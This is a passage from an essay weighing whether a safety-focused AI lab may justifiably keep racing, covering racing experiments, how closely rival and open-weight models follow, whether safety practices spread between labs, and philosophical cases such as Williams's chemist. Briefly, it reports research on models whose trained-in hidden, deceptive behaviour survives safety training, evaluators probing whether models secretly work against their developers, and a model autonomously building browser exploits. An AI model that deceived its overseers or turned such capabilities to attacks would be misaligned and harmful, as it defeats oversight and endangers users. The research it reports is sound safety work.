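The two-lab row of the table is only a rough guide to what would happen if one of three labs closed. Gan holds the total danger at any given speed constant, however many labs there are. When three labs become two, each carries half of the danger instead of a third, so each has a stronger reason to slow down, and research falls to 11%. But a real lab's departure would not make its rivals' models more dangerous. If each lab's own danger stays the same, Gan's formula puts the two survivors' research at about 35% and the risk at about 56%. This risk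 is close to the one in the table, but it results mostly from the departed lab's danger disappearing, while the table's depends on the survivors slowing down a great deal. Neither version accounts for the survivors getting the departed lab's engineers and chips, as they surely would.

### An experiment on racing

How rivals respond to each other depends partly on human behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 paid online participants, who played in pairs as companies in a technological race. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

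The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, but each unsafe choice raised the chance that the winner would have a setback and lose everything. That chance was highest for a player who made only unsafe choices, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Participants took the risk surprisingly often. With a 90% maximum, two players in a nine-round race can expect about 59 units each if both always choose safe, and about 7 if both always choose unsafe. Players in that group still chose unsafe 56% of the time from the second round on, the same rate as in the 60% group, compared with 64% in the 10% group. The data did not support either of Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that their general willingness to take risks would predict their choices.

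The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rival's previous move. For a player who had just chosen safe in a level race, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. This result needs some caution because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Their planned analysis, which allows for the possibility that some pairs were more aggressive throughout, gives a ratio of only about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

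Falling behind affects players' choices less than the paper's title implies. Players who were behind did choose unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but after adjusting for earlier moves, the researchers found this mainly when both players had just chosen safe. There, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, a result that was only just statistically significant. When a player had just chosen unsafe and the rival had chosen safe, each step behind slightly lowered those odds. Winners had also played unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because unsafe moves are faster.

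The experiment is mildly encouraging for a lab considering restraint, since people seemed somewhat more likely to play safe against someone who had just done so. But the labs' situation is very different. Each player had only one rival and could easily see when that rival showed restraint, and a setback hurt only the winner. The players also had no investors or customers to answer to, as a company's directors do. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute.

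### Racing as a cause of racing

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, makes a similar argument about countries. They start from the prisoner's dilemma and question how much a country gains by racing alone. A lead in AI may not bring lasting dominance, because rivals can steal models, sabotage data centres or threaten to attack them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as each country gets when both hold back. If both race, each gets 1, and a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0.

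With these payoffs, a country does better by racing if its rival races, but not if the rival holds back, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing changes those expectations. A government that sees its rival racing may conclude that it must race too or be dominated, and may give up on an agreement that could have worked. A country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and it can still use deterrence or negotiation if the rival does.

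At the time, they did not think countries were really racing to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers were moving between labs and countries, and many advanced models were open-weight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall in 2026, adds that China's public statements and behavior do not clearly suggest it wants to reach superintelligence first, though it may feel compelled to try if the belief that there is a race spreads.

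A lab's best reply is that companies, unlike countries, are plainly racing already. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what someone should do if a rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that case unrealistic. It is much more realistic when the rivals are OpenAI and Google, which would still have to worry about investors, customers and each other if Anthropic stopped. Jakub Pachocki's account of OpenAI's research shows that competition drives the company, but competition from Google alone could be enough to do that.

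This seems a good reason to doubt that Anthropic could end the race by leaving, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to race as hard as it does. A lab that can't stop its rivals may still affect their speed, and the argument from expectations applies whenever a lab announces a bigger data centre or a faster research programme.

Another reply is that a careful leader can use its lead to gain time. Rendall and his co-authors quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use some of it to work on alignment. They object that a leader has to want to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the US government does. Anthropic's delay of Mythos is a partial example of a company doing so, and it was possible because Anthropic was ahead. A lab that had already stopped would have had no lead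 to use, and a less careful leader might have released such a model at once.

### How far behind the others are

How much time a lead gives a lab depends on how close the other developers are. The first premise of the replacement argument, that someone else will build powerful AI anyway, also depends on how close they are.

If Anthropic stopped, its nearest replacements would be OpenAI and Google. In October, *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the group's index of general capability (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with another Claude model. A later issue reported that a newer Claude model, Fable 5.2, set a record on the index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Because the lead changes this often, one lab stopping would not delay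 stronger models much. If Anthropic had never built Opus 5.5, customers could still have bought a model of about the same general ability from OpenAI.

Developers of open-weight models are further behind, and the gap depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI puts the average lag on its general index at three months. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

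Open models lag further behind closed ones on harder or less familiar tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the leading closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public test questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide to real ability.

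All these comparisons start when the leading model becomes available to testers, so they leave out any time a lab spends using a stronger model internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The lag behind the best existing model may be several months longer.

Even so, the followers are not far behind. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, working on its own, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and used them to build attacks that worked on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. If a careful lab had declined to build a model with that ability, it would have delayed others from getting the ability by months at most, provided that the followers could have developed it without that lab.

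### Followers that learn from leaders

That condition is important because we would expect a short lag if many developers could independently build the same thing, but also if followers were catching up with the leaders' help.

The distribution of computing power gives some reason to suspect that leading labs' work helps their competitors. Since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with a small fraction of the chips. Clever engineering may explain part of this, but repeating a discovery is also cheaper than making it. Once a leading lab shows that a method works, others can stop spending money on methods that don't work.

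Followers can also learn from the leaders' products through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can get those outputs by paying for ordinary access. The Japanese technology site @IT reports in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* that in late July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation by Chinese companies. The White House also raised the possibility of sanctions and of banning American companies from using Chinese models.

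People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

A lab could also speed up a foreign rival if its best model were stolen, even if it never sold that model to anyone. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level security scale on which only the top level would reliably stop a determined and well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three.

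Some evidence suggests that followers are doing more than copying. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. It would be hard to close the gap with the leaders that quickly by imitation alone. However, Mozilla advocates for open models, and its figures come from fitting a curve to limited data.

A lag of a few months also matters more when the leaders are improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. At that pace, a lab three months behind is missing as much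 progress as a lab six months behind was missing at the earlier pace.

A leading company could become harder to replace if the best models speed up research. It may pull away from companies without those models, and a rival that looks three months behind today could be much further behind next year. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with OpenAI or Google, which also have strong models, so its estimate can't be used to work out how much later powerful AI would arrive without Anthropic.

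Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could accelerate other developers. This casts doubt on the idea that a careful lab speeds up AI development only a little, since the company apparently believes its knowledge could help others build faster. Keeping the details secret is a sensible precaution, but they can still spread through leaks, employees who change jobs, and customers who study the finished model.

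If leading labs speed up the labs behind them, one lab's restraint removes only part of that effect. A Chinese developer that could no longer distil the newest Claude could turn to GPT or Gemini. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all slowed down, followers would soon have no stronger American model to copy and would have to make the next discoveries with far fewer chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that America cannot pause because China won't. His argument depends on Chinese labs keeping up their pace anyway. They might for a while, but their present speed is poor evidence of how fast they would go without anyone to follow.

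## Whether a careful lab at the front makes its rivals safer

Rivals that learn from a leading lab how to build stronger models may also learn how to build them more carefully. Dario Amodei calls this a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic can lower the overall risk from AI below what it would be if the company didn't exist. He means that Anthropic should show that responsible practices are possible and let "market-like forces" push the rest of the industry to adopt them, not that it should hurry to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

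His November essay describes four ways this could happen, listed in the first four rows below. The last row is a separate claim that Anthropic has made since its early days.

| Claim | How it would work | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques spread | The lab publishes a method and rivals adopt it | Rivals use the method and would not soon have developed it themselves |
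| Recruits and customers reward care | People choose the careful lab and say why, so rivals copy it | A rival changes a practice after losing people or sales over it |
| The public learns about the risks | The lab publishes detailed risk analyses | Outsiders find errors or dangers in them, and labs or governments respond |
| Laws follow | The lab supports rules that bind everyone | A law is stronger than it would have been without the lab |
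| Safety research needs the strongest models | Some dangers appear only in very capable systems | Important results that nobody could have got from weaker models or as a visitor to another lab |

It is not enough that a rival acted after Anthropic did, because the rival might have done the same anyway.

### How safety policies spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of danger that a model might reach and the safeguards the company would add at each one. No lab had published such a policy before. According to GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Anthropic (2026) lists this among the successes of its strategy and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months.

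That is accurate for OpenAI, which published its framework in December 2023. DeepMind took eight months, publishing its framework in May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs that month, though xAI's was only a draft. For these four companies, the promise to governments probably mattered more than Anthropic's example. Some signatories, including Mistral, missed the deadline.

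Anthropic has a better claim to have influenced what the frameworks contain, since such frameworks already existed when governments asked for them at Seoul. But METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea. The British government had also asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so OpenAI had more than one reason to write a framework that autumn.

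California, New York and the European Union now require frameworks of this kind. Most of the companies had published their frameworks before these rules came in, so the rules can't have caused the first wave, although some companies may have expected them. The rules do make the frameworks harder to abandon. A developer covered by California's law can weaken its framework but can't simply withdraw it.

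The spread of these policies is well documented, but how much Anthropic contributed to it is uncertain. The policies were also weak. When SaferAI scored twelve of them in 2025, even the best got about a third of the marks.

In the best-known case of rivals copying Anthropic, OpenAI followed it while Anthropic's models were still behind. OpenAI led with GPT-4 until March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable model available to the public.

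### Techniques that others adopt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the most widely adopted safety technique. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published an early version in 2017, and all the leading labs came to use it. But the technique also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which gave the labs a commercial reason to adopt it that they don't have for a safeguard that drives customers away.

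Protection against biological weapons is a harder test of whether a careful lab makes its rivals safer. In May 2025 Anthropic began using stricter classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since built similar ones. In July 2025 OpenAI introduced strong biological safeguards because it could not rule out that a new product would help novices cause serious harm. Two labs whose models become dangerous at about the same time may install the same protection without copying each other. Anthropic may still have influenced OpenAI indirectly, since OpenAI was acting under a framework that resembled Anthropic's.

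Labs can also share the tests they use. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of running its own safety tests on the other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models at least as well aligned as its own overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models did less well at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety, but since each lab had something to learn, it isn't evidence that one careful lab was raising the other's standards.

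### Research on the strongest models

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an early example of research that Anthropic thought required advanced models. In 2023 Evan Hubinger's team was preparing a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether standard safety training would remove the deception. In related results the team published in January 2024, hidden behaviour it had trained into models survived safety training and persisted most strongly in the largest models tested, so researchers with only small models would have underestimated the problem.

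This supports the claim that safety researchers need large models, but not that they need the best ones. Hubinger's team used models weaker than GPT-4, which had been on sale for ten months by then.

Anthropic's 2026 policy makes a stronger claim. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* quotes the policy's warning that if careful developers paused while others carried on, they "would lose their ability to do safety research". That seems exaggerated, because a lab that paused would keep the models it had already built and might arrange to study its rivals' models too. METR has never built a frontier model, but its staff now work on the newest ones inside Anthropic. However, a lab that admits outside researchers controls what they see and can end their access. The claim would be most convincing for a danger that appears first in the newest model at a lab that refuses access to outsiders.

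### Recruits and customers

Amodei's evidence about recruitment comes from his own experience. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many told him they chose it because of one of its responsible practices. He asks each of them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so.

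Amodei does not name a company or a practice, and a company can become interested in something without changing what it does. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests another problem in thezvi. People who want a job at Anthropic need to seem a good cultural fit, so they may cite a practice that had little to do with their decision. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. For now the only support for Amodei's account is his word, but former recruiters at OpenAI or Google could confirm it by naming a policy that changed because candidates kept raising the issue.

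He says that customers sometimes have a similar effect. But they can also reward carelessness, for example by choosing a rival because its biological filters are looser. Recruitment is a more plausible mechanism, because AI researchers tend to know and care more about catastrophic risk than a company choosing a chatbot for its biologists does.

### Information about the risks

Since February 2026 Anthropic has published risk reports, which explain how dangerous it considers its models and why it thinks it can go ahead with them. At the time, GovAI knew of no other frontier company that did this in a structured way. Mowshowitz now says that OpenAI also publishes useful risk reports, and that Google sometimes does. They may be imitating Anthropic, but new legal duties to report on risk could also explain the change.

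The reports do let outsiders find mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's first report on AI automating AI research and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also says that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

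Outsiders published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, so the evidence here does not depend on the company's account of itself. There is also some evidence of a wider effect. METR's later report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research led some people in the field to call for regulation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

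Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed one of its danger thresholds, the evidence would persuade other labs and governments to act. It admits that this hope failed. Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. This admission is more credible than the company's list of successes, because Anthropic had nothing to gain from making it.

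Mowshowitz worries that a lab could easily write a risk report that looks thorough but reveals little. These reports are useful when the people writing them want them to be, and the labs that most need scrutiny may not want that.

### California's SB 53

A law can bind rivals that don't want to follow anyone's example. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the first big AI company to endorse the bill, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

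The endorsement drew criticism in Washington. Fortune (2025) reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan accused safety groups of using their influence in one state to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit one's own company. Albergotti did not think Clark and Amodei were faking their concern. Anthropic said in its defence that it would prefer a single federal policy but that Congress was moving too slowly (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025).

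Anthropic's effect on the law is hard to establish. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, drew on recommendations from experts whom Newsom had convened. Encode, the advocacy group where Nathan Calvin works, was one of the bill's sponsors. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role, and an endorsement from a leading lab probably did make it harder to argue that the rules were unworkable. But the legislature might have passed the bill without that endorsement.

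A year earlier, Anthropic's influence had less clearly favored stronger rules. Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, was tougher, and Anthropic asked for changes that would limit what the state could do before a disaster. After Wiener accepted several of them, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

Since then, Anthropic has set both good and bad examples on SB 53. It helped get the law passed, then wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, separate from its main safety policy. In the list reprinted in thezvi, Calvin calls this framework weaker and complains that it has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. A rival could now do the same, giving California a thin document and promising more elsewhere, where no regulator can enforce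 the promise.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026 after the company had shown it privately to a few congressional offices, raised the same problem on a larger scale. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to the criticism in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi). Cimino said that federal law should override state law on AI safety only narrowly and in exchange for a very strong national standard. He promised to clarify that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz replied that the draft had not contained such a standard.

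By November Amodei was arguing that any federal bill should mainly set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas. That position sets a better example for other companies. But the lab improved its position under pressure from outside critics and a leak, not from a more careful rival.

### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026, in his first essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access to Anthropic's systems that employees have. Outlook India reports that the evaluators were to check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine the alignment of models during training. Sam Altman replied on X the same day, calling it a great idea and adding "we will do the same", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis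 also endorsed the essay.

This is the clearest example of the race to the top, because Altman said publicly what he was copying. But the two companies then had to decide what the pledge meant.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who knew about the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and within days one of the sources said the company's position had softened. Later in October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

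| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Each group gets selected models, data and records for an agreed task |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and restrictions on which staff they may talk to |
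| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

METR's position at Anthropic comes close to the original pledge, but the company's other evaluators have much less freedom. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, started in that tier.

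OpenAI's programme is further from what Altman promised. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes what each group will do. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in one large training run, which is less than METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

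This is serious work, and OpenAI allowed it voluntarily. But as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was one of the main purposes of the original proposal. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo independently verifies it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that conversations with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots".

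Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired in October, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

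It isn't certain that OpenAI's programme exists because of Anthropic. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. When OpenAI announced its assessors, it presented them as part of complying with the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

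The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. But under it, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised outside audits. Amodei says the steps advocated in the accord are similar to those he had proposed, and his pledge may have helped bring that about.

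The labs had other reasons to invite evaluators that autumn. Their models had broken into real organisations, the public was alarmed, and both companies were preparing to sell shares. Experts told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). Amodei's theory is that labs will adopt good practices even for selfish reasons. But a lab with those reasons may copy a rival's announcement of a practice without adopting the practice itself.

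### Bad examples spread too

Rivals that copy a careful lab's safeguards also respond to its products, including some it hasn't released. In the summer of 2022, Amodei decided not to release the first Claude, to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME quotes Amodei saying that holding back was probably right, though "not totally clear-cut".

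Anthropic may even have hastened OpenAI's release of ChatGPT without releasing anything itself. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours had reached OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. According to three people who were at OpenAI, its leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. Anthropic's caution with its model persuaded many people who worried about AI that it was sincere, but if this account is correct, the model's existence also helped to cause the release that started the race. ChatGPT alarmed Google into announcing its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023.

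Weaker promises can spread as well. Anthropic's first safety policy had a competitor clause that applied only in an extreme emergency. GovAI notes that the second version broadened it to let Anthropic loosen its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 as an excuse to weaken theirs. As with stronger promises, though, the evidence doesn't establish imitation, since OpenAI faced the same competitive pressure as Anthropic and could have added the clause without copying it.

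On other questions, rivals have not followed Anthropic. Amodei told Calvin that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling to businesses under Chinese control and was "still" the only one. In July 2026 it refused to sign an open letter supporting a permissive policy on open-weight models. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed. The article accuses Anthropic of wanting to control the technology for itself. That suspicion makes it easy for rivals to dismiss Anthropic's example.

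Overall, the practices that spread quickly were ones a company could adopt easily, such as publishing a framework, or reshape to suit itself, such as giving evaluators access. Refusing customers and opposing open models required more sacrifice, and Anthropic remained alone in doing so.

### Two races at once

Amodei accepts that his strategy has a drawback, writing that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

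This is hard to reconcile with a remark Calvin attributes to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic reportedly made the remark after the White House accord, and Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Amodei's footnote fits the record more closely, since Anthropic was behind OpenAI when it published the policy that others copied in 2023, and roughly level with OpenAI when Altman matched the pledge on evaluators.

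Suppose the careful lab in the earlier example, with a 10% risk against 20% for each of its two rivals, can influence those rivals. If it is in second place, it persuades them to cut their risk to 19%, but its presence speeds up the race and raises the total risk by a twentieth, to 16.8%. If it leads, it has twice the influence, and its rivals' risk falls to 18%. Leading is still the worse choice if the faster race raises the total risk by more than about 9.6%. If leading also gave the lab a 40% chance of building the decisive system, that threshold would be about 13.5%.

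Mowshowitz objects in thezvi that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to "the top", and that it draws its rivals into both. He thinks the top is "woefully inadequate", so the second race doesn't justify the first, especially since a lab can raise its rivals' standards from second or joint first place. The AI Safety Index partly supports his low opinion of the top. If every other lab had matched Anthropic's practices in July 2026, the whole industry would have scored a D+ for existential safety.

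Defenders can reply that no lab behind the frontier has influenced other labs' safety practices as much as those at the front have. That appears to be true, but there are few labs to compare, because most of those further behind have not tried to lead on safety. The closest test is Anthropic in 2023, when it was only slightly behind. The reply also leaves out the influence of outsiders. METR helped develop the idea of a safety policy without building a frontier model, governments at the Seoul summit got 16 companies to promise one, and California made such policies compulsory. But Anthropic showed that a company could adopt these measures and still compete, which outsiders could not have done.

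Whether safer rivals are worth a faster race depends on how much careful practice can achieve. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. If so, spreading good safeguards through the industry could be worth a somewhat faster race. But if nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, rivals that copy all of Anthropic's safeguards would still lack the most important one and would need it sooner. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would find out.

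A law could slow the race to superintelligence while still letting labs compete on safety. In his November essay, Amodei proposes such a law, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and writes that Anthropic has begun to follow the proposal's principles voluntarily. If rivals match those first steps only as loosely as OpenAI matched the pledge on evaluators, the race will not slow much.

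## Whether a better outcome can justify taking part

Even if a careful lab lowers the total risk by staying in the race, the replacement argument still depends on the moral premise that a lab may do whatever makes the outcome better. Many philosophers reject that premise, and their best-known counterexample is Bernard Williams's case of a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research.

### George the chemist

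In *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. George is in poor health, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to someone who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

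Glover's weapons scientist expected an equally qualified person to replace him, so his refusal would change nothing. George's refusal would make things worse, and careful labs say the same would happen if they refused to build stronger models.

Utilitarians judge an act by how much welfare it produces overall, so they would have George take the job and would think the answer obvious. Williams objected in 1973 that this makes George answerable for what other people do. If he refuses and the keener chemist invents a new nerve gas, utilitarians count that against George as if he had invented it himself. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes on the argument, calls this doctrine negative responsibility. Williams put more weight on integrity. George opposes these weapons out of deep conviction, and if he must drop that conviction whenever other people's plans make dropping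 it better for overall welfare, it is hard to see how he was ever committed to it.

Utilitarians can reply that George is being squeamish, keeping a clear conscience while other people face worse weapons. Williams answers that this adds no new fact to the case. Utilitarians are inviting George to see his own feelings as they would, and whether he should do that is what they and Williams disagree about.

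Williams also rejected an easier defence of George's refusal, that taking the job would set a bad example. Hardly anyone would hear of George's decision, so few would copy it. The argument is much stronger for a frontier lab because its refusal would be public.

Even Williams did not think integrity should always come first. In his other story, Jim, a visitor to a small South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty local people. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, quotes Williams's view that the utilitarian is "probably right in this case". Williams objected only to how easily utilitarians reach that answer. If saving nineteen people can outweigh Jim's integrity, a real reduction in the chance of human extinction could presumably outweigh a lab's integrity.

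MacAskill doubts that integrity is at stake in many such cases. Someone may oppose an industry because the people in it usually do harm, but he thinks it is a mistake to refuse a particular job there on principle if it would serve the concern behind that opposition. His example is Friedrich Engels, who worked for a family firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. Anthropic's founders could similarly say that they dislike the AI race and take part to make it safer. But Engels did little to strengthen capitalism by working for one firm, whereas a lab like Anthropic builds the technology its founders fear.

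Another of MacAskill's tests is whether anyone ends up worse off. He imagines Sophie, an engineer who takes a well-paid job at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. Somebody else would have done the job and caused at least as much pollution, so well-informed victims of climate change would want her to take it. A lab could pass this test too. In the earlier worked example, if the careful lab stays, everybody's risk falls from 20% to 16.7%, ignoring any speed-up. Everyone would then have a selfish reason to want it to stay, as long as the rivals race regardless and the extra competitor does not bring the danger forward by years.

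MacAskill did not extend this reasoning to careers such as contract killing. He later argued in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017) that taking work that directly causes serious harm is nearly always a mistake, even if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. This warning applies with some force to AI companies, because the people who estimate the benefits of continuing to compete usually own shares in those companies.

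### Rotblat left and Schindler stayed

Joseph Rotblat and Oskar Schindler both helped to make weapons during the Second World War. People admire Rotblat for leaving and Schindler for staying.

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. He wanted a deterrent in case Hitler got the bomb, according to the introduction to the *Rotblat Account* published by a museum of nuclear history. The Independent reports that he overheard an American general say the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He is quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* as saying that he had doubted for some time that his presence was justified, but carried on because the Germans might still find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project long before, and he resigned. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he called the work a traumatic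 experience that had affected him all his life.

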